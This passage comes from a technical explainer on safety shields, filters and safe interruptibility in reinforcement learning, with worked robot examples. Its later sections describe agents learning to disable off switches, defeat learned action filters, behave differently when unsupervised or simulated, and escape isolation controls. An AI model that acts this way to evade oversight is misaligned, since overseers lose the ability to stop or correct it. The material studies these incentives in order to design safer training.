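The designer also needs a model of the tank. It can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the real tank might do. Here, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. The agent has to learn about the heater's energy use, but the model leaves out the heater because the rule doesn't involve it.

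An algorithm combines the rule and the model into a game with 602 states. At each turn, the environment chooses any observation the model permits, and the system chooses an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The algorithm uses the same backward elimination to find the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game in this region.

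The resulting shield has two automatically computed thresholds. It won't open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres. It keeps the valve open below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action would create a chance of breaking the rule no matter what the agent did next.

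They tested shields on agents in two gridworlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the examples with reported times. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In one gridworld, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the best score, but a shielded agent did. In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and had no effect on the score.

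### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three ways a shield can prevent unsafe actions. Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the unsafe one, such as a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. Action projection substitutes the closest safe action. Action masking restricts the agent to safe actions before it chooses.

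When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others. If the robot at A would move to V with probability 0.9, wait with 0.06 and go back with 0.04, the mask changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

Continuous actions such as motor torques are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the range of actions to fit inside the safe range, which works only if both ranges have the same centre. For example, if the agent can choose any steering value from −1 to 1 but only values from −0.2 to 0.2 are currently safe, the chosen value is multiplied by 0.2.

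| Method | Executed action if the agent chooses 0.8 | Executed action if the agent chooses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a random safe action | Anything from −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Replacement with a failsafe action of 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Projection | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Rescaling changes even the choice of 0.1, which was already safe. The agent can still reach every safe action, but it has to learn which action each choice produces in each state.

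### Shields for continuous systems

Temporal-logic synthesis requires a finite model, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it practical only when there are few states. Engineers more often use methods from control theory for vehicles and robots.

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state. The number is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and in a simple version the filter allows only actions that satisfy

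dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. For example, let h be a robot's distance from a vase in metres, with α = 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but at no more than 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres. If the action affects the motion linearly, a computer can quickly find the closest action that satisfies the inequality, so barrier functions suit projection well. The hard part is finding h. Distance alone works only if the robot can change speed instantly, and a heavy robot also needs room to brake. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles make the search for h harder still.

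A predictive filter plans ahead at every step. It looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, stays safe throughout, and ends in a state where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. If it finds a plan, it carries out the first action and then plans again. If it finds none, it continues with the last plan it found, which still ends safely. This is harder around people and vehicles, because a good place to stop now may be in someone's path a few seconds later.

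A safety value function stores the result of the backward calculation as a number for each state. The number is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from that state if it acts as safely as possible, and a negative value means that failure may be unavoidable. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis can calculate these values for complicated shapes and the worst possible disturbances. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four. A neural network can approximate the function for larger systems, but without the guarantee. A network that estimates future harm from both a state and an action is called a safety critic.

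### Comparing the methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, and holding a drone steady in two dimensions while random disturbances push it. They trained agents with TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one for continuous and one for discrete actions, using ten random seeds for each. All the shields used the same set of safe states, so they differed only in how they handled unsafe actions.

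No shielded agent violated the safety rule, but unshielded agents did, even after their learning had converged. In the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened less often than projection. Projection puts the executed action on the edge of the safe range, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with hardly any choice. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution. Continuous masking worked well for the pendulum and gave mixed results for the drone.

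The researchers also tried subtracting a constant penalty from the reward whenever the shield changed an action. With both replacement and projection, this produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and the agents outperformed the average unshielded agent. The penalty weight matters less than when the penalty was the only protection. If the weight is too small, the agent may rely on the shield more often and earn less, but it still can't carry out an unsafe action.

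The ranking may not hold elsewhere. In both tasks the agent earns reward for staying near a balanced position, which is probably also the safest position, so reward and safety rarely conflict. For the robot at V, they do conflict. The earlier comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues review do not settle the ranking either. Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned a driving task slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang found that agents reached their goals less often with discrete masking than with projection, possibly because the masked agent had only three actions available.

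### Does a shield reduce the best achievable return?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a shield need not make an agent worse at its task if the shield is permissive enough and the agent trains with it in place.

Their theorem concerns failures that must never happen, as opposed to failures that must be rare. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever with probability 1. In each state s in Ω, an action is safe if the next state is certain to be in Ω as well. A perfect filter φ is a function that takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It has two properties:

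- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The filtered Markov decision process treats this filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes a, but the next state and the reward depend on φ(s, a):

P_φ(s′|s, a) = P(s′|s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Oh and colleagues assume that Ω contains at least one state, that every training episode starts inside it, and that a perfect filter exists. They also assume that the filter, the environment's dynamics and the rewards stay fixed, that rewards are bounded, and that γ is below 1. Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees that the agent never fails during training. It also guarantees that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind converges on the filtered one, provided its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. Finally, if a policy's value is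 within ε of the best in the filtered process, then running that policy through the same filter in the original environment achieves a value within ε of the best safe policy's.

Training is safe by the definition of the filter, and it converges because the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards.

The proof of optimality compares two Bellman equations. In the original problem, restricted to safe actions, the best value satisfies

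V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

In the filtered process, the maximum is over all proposed actions, but the action executed is φ(s, a), which is always safe. The agent can execute any safe action by proposing it. The two maxima therefore cover the same executed actions, and the equations are identical. With γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best achievable value is the same in both problems. A policy also earns the same return in the filtered process as when it runs through the filter in the real environment, because it executes the same actions.

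Our robot illustrates the argument, although its rewards are not discounted. Suppose the filter replaces any move from A to V with waiting. Going back from A to S is then worth 11, while waiting and proposing the move to V are both worth 10. At S, the door to A is worth 10 and the other door is worth 12. An agent that learns these values takes the long route and earns 12, the best return possible without breaking the object, even though it has never received a penalty or seen a broken object.

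The agent must learn these values with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues call the policy agnostic to the filter, meaning it receives no information about the filter and no penalty for triggering it, but all its experience still comes from the filtered environment. The theorem does not cover a policy trained without the filter, such as our task-only robot, which would go to A and propose V indefinitely.

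The optimality result also depends on the filter allowing every safe action. If a cautious filter also blocked a narrow doorway on the long route, the robot could never reach the goal. Training would then find the best policy the filter permits, which might be to wait at S.

### A test in Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the first, the car has to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the second, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. They used soft actor-critic with two different filters and compared it with CPO and unfiltered soft actor-critic. They ran each method with five seeds. In the unfiltered version, a violation ended the episode, which acts as an implicit penalty.

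Both filters use a fallback policy trained to keep the car safe. The value-based filter looks up a learned safety value and switches to the fallback if the value is too low. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the car comes to a stop without a violation. A stationary car is safe in these tasks because nothing else moves towards it.

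The rollout filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some because its network only approximates the true safety value, but it had fewer than the unfiltered agent or CPO. With either filter, the final return was at least as high as without one. In the circle task, the agent learned faster and earned a higher return with the rollout filter than with any other method. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed unproductive attempts to drive too close to the wall. The filter affected learning speed less in the other task, where the car could often reach its goal without coming near an obstacle.

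Zero violations is a strong result, but the rollout filter simulated the same dynamics that the car then experienced. A filter for a real car would have to predict the effects of tyres and road surfaces. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps. That much prior training is reasonable if the fallback can learn in simulation and then serve many tasks, but the experiment does not show that a real robot could learn everything from scratch without an accident. Both filters rely on learned components and may block safe actions, so the experiment supports the theorem's conclusion without satisfying all its assumptions.

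### Probabilistic shields

If every route carries some risk, the agent cannot be certain of avoiding harm from any state, so a perfect filter, as Oh and colleagues define it, cannot exist. Even where complete safety is possible, a classical shield blocks every action that adds any chance of harm. Probabilistic shields allow some risk, which makes them useful in more situations but much harder to get right.

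An obvious approach is to allow any action whose own risk is at most 0.01. But the risks add up over an episode. If the agent takes a risk of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If a shield allows a 1% risk of a safety violation at each step, the total risk can reach about 10% after 10 steps and over 99% after 500. A limit of 0.01% per step would keep the total below 1% over 100 steps. It would also block a single action with a 0.5% risk on an otherwise safe trip, even though the trip's total risk would be well below 1%.

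*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a well-known family of probabilistic shields guarantees nothing about the probability of harm over a whole episode, because these shields consider each step separately. They compare the risk after an action with the lowest risk achievable from the current state, and block the action if the difference or the ratio is too large.

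A shield could instead keep track of the risk taken so far. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Their proof uses an example with five states, retold here with a robot. A lift takes the robot upstairs or downstairs with equal probability. Each floor has a shortcut on which the robot is certain to break an object, and the owner accepts a breakage probability of at most 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one floor, whichever it is, is therefore acceptable. A shield that leaves all such policies alone has to allow both shortcuts, so it also allows a policy that takes the shortcut on either floor and always breaks something.

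When the robot proposes the shortcut upstairs, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done downstairs. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with the acceptable policy that uses the shortcut only upstairs. If it allows the shortcut, it must block the one downstairs to stay within the limit, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues describe several ways to give up one of the two properties.

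| Shield | Shortcut upstairs | Shortcut downstairs | Highest possible breakage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 1 |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Saturated (one of several) | Allowed | Blocked | 0.5 |

The optimistic shield calculates risk as if the policy would behave as safely as possible everywhere else, while the pessimistic shield calculates it as if the policy would behave as unsafely as possible. A saturated shield guarantees that risk stays within the limit, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. There are usually many saturated shields, and the policies each one permits depend on what the designer chooses to allow first.

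Heck and colleagues build this kind of shield by starting with a classical shield and considering the agent's choices one at a time. For each choice, an algorithm calculates the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause if the shield allowed that choice. If the probability is within the limit, the algorithm changes the shield to allow the choice. The algorithm can use old logs or run after each episode, so the shield becomes less restrictive with experience.

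The updates must wait until the episode is over. If the algorithm ran as soon as the robot left the lift, it would allow the shortcut on whichever floor the robot had reached, because allowing either shortcut alone is acceptable. The robot would then break an object every time, even though each shield along the way satisfied the limit.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a power-management problem. The table gives results for agents trained only on the task. Each shield's entry gives the probability of harm, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

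| Task and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Step-by-step probabilistic shield | Shield updated after each episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% |
| Smaller drone task, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |

The step-by-step shield behaved like a classical shield in the corridor and had no effect in the other two cases. The new shield stayed within the limit while allowing more choices than the classical shield, but it was not always the most permissive of the shields that met the limit. In the smaller drone task, with a randomly moving agent and a limit of 0.2, the step-by-step shield happened to stay within the limit and allowed 84% of choices, compared with 72% for the new shield.

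The calculations are practical in models of up to about 87,000 states, where the prototype handled at least 700 decisions per second and the shields needed less than 500 megabytes of additional memory. The prototype uses an existing probability-checking program called Storm, and Heck and colleagues have published the code. The shields need a lot of data, though, and in most of the tests they took about 40,000 construction steps to approach their final permissiveness. They also require the exact probability of every transition, which a designer rarely has outside a simulation.

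### When the model or the rule is wrong

All these guarantees are only as good as the model and the rule behind them. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so an observation that the model rules out counts as a win for the system. From that point on, every action counts as safe. If the water tank sprang a leak, the shield could stop protecting it when the danger was greatest.

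Designers can reduce this dependence by building a robust shield, which works for a range of possible dynamics. If the corridor floor may be slippery, so that a moving robot can slide up to one cell too far at each step, the backward calculation gives larger safety distances.

| Speed | Free cells needed on a dry floor | Free cells needed if the floor may be slippery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
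| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

A shield designed for the dry floor would allow a speed of 3 with three free cells ahead. On a slippery floor, the robot could cross all three in its first braking step and hit the vase in the next. The robust shield prevents this, but it also slows the robot on a dry floor. If the designer accounts for too many possibilities, the only safe action left may be to stand still.

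Engineers can also test a model against recordings of the real system, a procedure called conformance checking, or estimate the size of disturbances from data. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which the designer supplies several candidate models and the guarantee holds if at least one of them is correct. Other methods learn the safety model during training. Heck and colleagues think these methods could be combined with their shields, but the overall guarantee would then require the learned model's accuracy to be guaranteed too.

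The shield also needs the right information about the current state. In the Seaquest test, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to measure these. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a provably safe system also needs a perception system whose errors stay within known bounds.

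Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable if the safety of an action depends on the state, because without one a shield can't tell which actions to block. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to the safety rule, so it is often much simpler than the environment and easier to check than a trained network. This is a good argument for shields in systems such as water tanks, where engineers understand the physics and can specify the danger, but a weaker one where the harm is hard to describe.

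Training also predictably favors harmful routes that an incomplete rule leaves open, if they earn more than the safe ones. Suppose a third route takes six moves and breaks a different object, which the rule doesn't mention. A robot that trains behind the shield can no longer drive through V. The new route has a return of 14 and the long one has a return of 12, so the robot learns to break the other object.

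## Whether the policy knows about the constraint

Behind a shield that turns the move into V into a wait at A, our robot can learn the long route, as the perfect-filter theorem predicts. If the training program keeps slightly different records, the same robot behind the same shield drives to A and proposes the move into V for ever. We might say of either robot that it doesn't know about the shield, but this could mean several things:

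- The constraint is *unobserved* if nothing in the agent's observations reveals it.
- The constraint is *ignored* if it has no effect on what the agent learns, so that training leads to the same policy with or without it.
- The constraint is *unrepresented* if nothing inside the trained policy stands for it.

The robot observes only its position, so it does not observe the shield in either case. The shield still affected what the long-route robot learned, because every blocked move used up a step, which changed the Q-values just as any other delay would. A constraint can therefore shape a policy through its consequences alone. In one of Gallego's tasks, the instructions describe a bottle of whisky as an item worth +5 and leave out its effect on later moves, so an agent can discover that effect only through experience.

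It is harder to tell whether a policy represents a constraint. Training lowers the numbers for A in the robot's table, but a locked door between A and V would lead to the same numbers, so no entry represents a shield in particular. A neural network might contain something closer to a model of the shield. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity to find out, because behaviour can show whether an algorithm ignores a constraint but not how the policy represents it.

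Designers can also make a constraint observable, for example with a warning light or by giving a language model its rules in words, but the policy can then also observe when the constraint is absent. In the absent-supervisor task described earlier, Leike and colleagues let the agent observe whether the supervisor was present, and the best policy crosses the forbidden tile only when the supervisor is absent. If the agent could not observe this, crossing would return 47 in half the episodes and 17 in the other half, an average of 32, so the best policy would always be to go round, which returns 41. In practice, the supervisor's presence is hard to hide because observations usually contain other clues to it.

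### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how people could intervene without changing what an agent learns about its task. Their example is a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying boxes is more important, so it earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. The robot earns nothing for those interrupted trips, so it has a stronger incentive to stay inside and sort, although nobody meant to change the task.

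Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy instead of an event in the environment. The agent then acts according to

θI(s)π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a|s)

where π is its ordinary policy and π_INT is the policy that people impose, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. In the simplest case, I(s) is 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, and θ is the probability that the interruption goes ahead. An agent is safely interruptible if π still converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

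Q-learning has this property because its update uses the best value in the next state, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa doesn't, because its update uses the action taken, even if someone forced it. Suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent can either stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total, or follow a plan that includes a second state and earns 1 per step, which is worth 2. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second state, and interrupted steps there earn nothing, the second plan is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning still learns the second plan, while Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change to Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, which updates its values with an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy, even when the agent has just carried out a different one.

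The interruptions have to be random, because an agent that people always stop at the same point would never find out what lies beyond it. θ can still rise towards 1 over time. Orseau and Armstrong also construct a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that no real computer could run. This version learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, and they offer it as a counterexample to the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being shut down. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible as easily.

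### Modified-action Markov decision processes

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions, including shields, human overrides and damaged motors. A modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is an ordinary MDP with an additional function P_A(a|π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s if the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is π(a|s), and masking is one way of changing it. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

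Several definitions of the best policy agree in an ordinary MDP but differ in a MAMDP. One defines it as the policy that maximises the return the agent actually receives. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by testing many variants of a policy and moving towards those that score well. The return depends on the executed actions, so a policy that copes well with the modifications has an advantage.

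Q-learning aims instead to satisfy the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as if every proposed action were executed. Langlois and Everitt consider this one of their more significant results.

Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of a next action a′, and in a MAMDP there are two candidates for a′. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, so it ignores P_A. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is executed next, so its values include the effect of later modifications, but it still chooses the current action as if that action were certain to be executed.

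Langlois and Everitt prove that tabular Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the unmodified problem if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa also needs its equations to have a solution, which they don't always have. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ignores modifications, which makes it a counterexample to Leike and colleagues' suggestion that off-policy algorithms ignore modifications and on-policy ones respond to them.

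An algorithm that responds to modifications may learn to get around them in two ways. The agent can move to states where the modifications are weaker, for example by disabling an off switch, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also adjust its proposals so that they don't trigger the constraint, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. Reward maximisation creates both incentives, empirical Sarsa creates only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither. In a test with a supervisor who checked the policy in simulation, only the reward-maximising algorithm learned to behave differently when simulated.

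### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms on two gridworlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent has to pass through a narrow corridor in a warehouse, where it has a 50% chance of being held in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can prevent this by detouring to press a button. According to Gallego, an uninterrupted agent earns 42 if it takes the direct route and 38 if it presses the button first. An interrupted agent earns −100. The direct route therefore earns (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button.

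In the other gridworld, a bottle of whisky is on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on the environment replaces the agent's action with a random one 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt made the grid smaller than the original and biased the random actions away from the goal.

| Algorithm | Next value used for learning | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
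|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Action drawn from the agent's policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Executed action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None; uses the whole return | Yes | No |

The answers record which way the trained policy was most likely to turn at its first opportunity. Virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies in the off-switch task, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

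No algorithm behaved as people would want in both tasks. Q-learning assumes that the agent's chosen actions will always be carried out, so it compares 42 with 38 and leaves the button alone, but it also treats the whisky as reward with no downside. An algorithm that accounts for lost control avoids the whisky, but it also has a reason to disable the off switch.

The designer can get both results by choosing what to record. If the program records the agent's proposed action instead of the random one that replaced it, the whisky's effects look like part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. The program can still record forced actions when people use the off switch. For this to work, the designer must decide in advance which interventions the agent should learn from, and the modification must depend only on the current state and the policy's choices there.

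These results may not carry over to the policy-gradient methods used in much of deep reinforcement learning. In another test, the agent chose among actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly proposed the action worth −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals almost equally between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, which Langlois and Everitt leave to future work to explain precisely.

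### What the robot learns behind a shield

The same choice of what to record determines what our robot learns. Suppose training without a shield gave it a table whose values at A are 17 for moving to V, 16 for waiting and 15 for going back. We then turn on the shield and continue training with Q-learning, using α = 1 and no discounting.

If the program records the proposed move, it logs the first blocked attempt as a move towards V that earned −1 and left the robot at A. The best value at A is 17, so the update sets the move's value to −1 + 17 = 16. As the robot tries its other options, the values at A and S keep falling. Eventually the door to A is worth less than 12, and the robot takes the long route.

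If the program records only the executed wait, the update leaves the value of waiting at −1 + 17 = 16. The value of moving to V stays at 17 because the shield never lets the robot make that move. The robot therefore proposes that move at every step and never leaves A.

With empirical Sarsa, each forced wait lowers the value of waiting by 1, and the next time the robot enters A, this low value reduces the value of the door at S. The robot soon learns to take the long route. But the move from A to V still has a value of 17, so the robot would propose that move again if placed at A.

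| Algorithm and record | Behaviour from S with the shield | Behaviour from S without it | Behaviour from A without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, proposed move | Long route | Long route | Goes back to S |
| Q-learning, executed wait | Stuck at A | Breaks the object | Breaks the object |
| Empirical Sarsa, executed wait | Long route | Long route | Breaks the object |

The last two columns assume that we freeze the policy before removing the shield. If the first robot kept learning and explored V, it would find the short route open again and return to it, because nothing in the reward protects the object.

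A permanent shield also violates a condition of the convergence results for Q-learning, which require the agent to keep trying every action. Suppose we start with a new table and record executed actions. The blocked move is never executed, so it keeps its arbitrary starting value, and what the robot learns depends on that value. If every entry starts at 0, the robot learns the long route with enough exploration, but if every entry starts at 20, it gets stuck at A.

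### Training a policy to act safely without its shield

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, train agents behind a shield they intend to remove. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting state and a safety critic. If the critic rates a proposed action as riskier than the backup's by more than a threshold η, the backup takes over. But the learner's record shows the proposed action, a reward of −1 and a move to a state that the agent can never leave and that earns nothing.

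An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can learn from these records. The agent's other rewards must be between 0 and 1, so ending the episode always loses future reward. Our robot's −1 per step is outside this range, so if the goal were worth too little, the robot would get more reward by triggering the backup and ending the episode early.

Wagener and colleagues prove bounds on both safety and performance after the shield is gone. The discounted probability that the trained policy reaches an unsafe state is at most

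backup's estimated risk + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

where σ allows for errors in the safety critic and ε is the amount by which training fell short of the best return in the modified problem. With γ = 0.99, no error in the critic and η = 0.0005, the middle term adds 0.05. The return is within 2P/(1 − γ) + ε of any comparison policy's, where P is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger an intervention. If P is 0.01, the first part is 2, out of a maximum return of 100. The agent loses more if the best behaviour often crosses the line where the backup takes over.

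Experiments with SAILR used a simulated point robot and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. During training, SAILR violated the safety rule far less often than CPO and two methods based on an adjustable multiplier. On the half-cheetah, its return after training was comparable to CPO's.

One version of SAILR had no violations on the half-cheetah during training, when a shield blocked unsafe actions, but was consistently unsafe afterwards without the shield. This version predicted the robot's height only one step ahead, so the robot could probably reach states where the shield would block every action. The training data then contains no safe action for the policy to learn in those states, and the reward earned on the way there can outweigh the penalty for triggering the shield. Versions that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe after training. A perfect safety record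 with a shield is therefore poor evidence that the policy is safe without one.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, make a similar attempt with control barrier functions. During training, a filter replaces each unsafe velocity with the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition, and the reward includes an extra term:

min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Here v is the proposed velocity and v_safe is the filtered velocity that the robot executes. The first part measures how badly v violates the barrier condition, and the second penalises the distance between v and v_safe. In the earlier example, a robot 2 metres from a vase could approach at no more than 1 metre per second. If it proposes 1.5 metres per second, the first part is −0.5 and the second, with σ = 0.5, is about −0.63. Yang and colleagues multiply the sum by 100 in their navigation test.

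In that test, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Extra reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. All four versions received a small penalty for collisions, but the filter prevented the collisions that would have taught the robot to avoid them. The robot also lost little when the filter corrected an unsafe proposal, since it could often slide past an obstacle it had headed for. Our robot learned the long route because the shield held it at A. If the shield had instead steered it round V with one extra move, going through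 A would have taken five moves and returned 15. The robot would then have kept proposing V and would have broken the object as soon as we removed the shield.

The reward term accounts for most of the improvement without the filter. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be chance, although the gap was wider, at 91.7% against 87.6%, when the researchers trained and tested with disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter's clearer benefits were faster learning and safety during training.

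Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter, partly because noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to use on it. The robot steered round obstacles even when its commands sent it towards them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where a robot trained without the barrier terms stumbled. They did not report success rates for these demonstrations. The stair training also included a modified reward for lifting the feet and a penalty on foot forces, so the barrier terms may not explain the whole difference.

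### Ignoring the shield or planning around it

The best argument for having an agent ignore a constraint is that the agent then has no reason to interfere with it. Suppose our robot can turn the shield off with a switch at S, which takes one step. Turning the shield off and taking the short route returns 15, while the long route returns 12. A robot that records its proposed moves will learn to use the switch and break the object. A penalty for triggering the shield would not prevent this, because the shield would be off. A robot that records executed waits has 16 in its table for going straight to A and 15 for using the switch first, so it doesn't use the switch.

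But that robot also gets stuck at A, and it breaks the object if the shield ever fails. Ignoring a constraint makes more sense when interventions are rare or temporary and give little information about how the task should be done. Whether the robot should ignore shutdowns is debatable even in the warehouse example. If it keeps raining half the time, a robot that ignores them will keep making trips that end with someone carrying it indoors, and the owner might reasonably prefer it to sort boxes on wet days.

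When the rule is permanent, an agent that learns from the constraint's effects has clear advantages. It can choose a route that the shield won't block, and with suitable training it can behave fairly safely if the shield fails. The designer then has to ensure that no action available to the agent can weaken the shield. This is manageable for a robot whose shield runs on a separate controller, but much harder for agents with broad access to computer systems, like those in the Hugging Face incident, which got past the controls meant to isolate them.

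Sometimes an agent should prepare for an interruption without trying to prevent it. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people stop for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, which should leave its work in a safe state beforehand. An agent that ignores interruptions can't prepare for them, and an ordinary reward-maximising agent may also try to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

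## Adding constraints to a policy that is already trained

Most of the agents in the last section were given constraints while they were still learning, but often the policy is already trained before anyone adds a constraint. For example, a company may train or buy a robot that does its task well and only later find out that customers mind when it breaks things. The company can then freeze the policy and put a shield in front of it, resume training with a cost, or train a second policy that edits the first one's actions or takes over in dangerous situations.

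| Retrofit | What the owner needs | What she can guarantee | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield a frozen policy | A model of the danger or a good safety critic, but no access to the policy's parameters | No harm, whatever the policy proposes, if the model is right | Anything from an improvement to complete failure, because the policy can't adapt |
| Resume training with a cost | A cost signal, somewhere to practise and usually the policy's parameters | At best a limit on average cost, which holds approximately | Can reach the best return the constraint allows |
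| Train a second policy | A cost signal and experience of unsafe states | Nothing strict, unless the safety critic is exact | Depends largely on whether the first policy can adapt too |

Many methods combine these options, for example by resuming training behind a shield.

### The robot stuck at A

A shield that blocks every unsafe action can still make a frozen policy fail at its task. When the shield masks V, the frozen robot gets stuck at A, as it did in the last section when the program recorded only executed waits. Its values there stay at 16 for waiting and 15 for going back to S, so it waits forever. In a 20-step episode, it moves once, waits 19 times and breaks nothing, for a return of −20.

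Removing the wait action doesn't help. The robot goes back to S, where the door to A still has the highest value, so it enters A again. It moves between S and A until time runs out, and the return is again −20.

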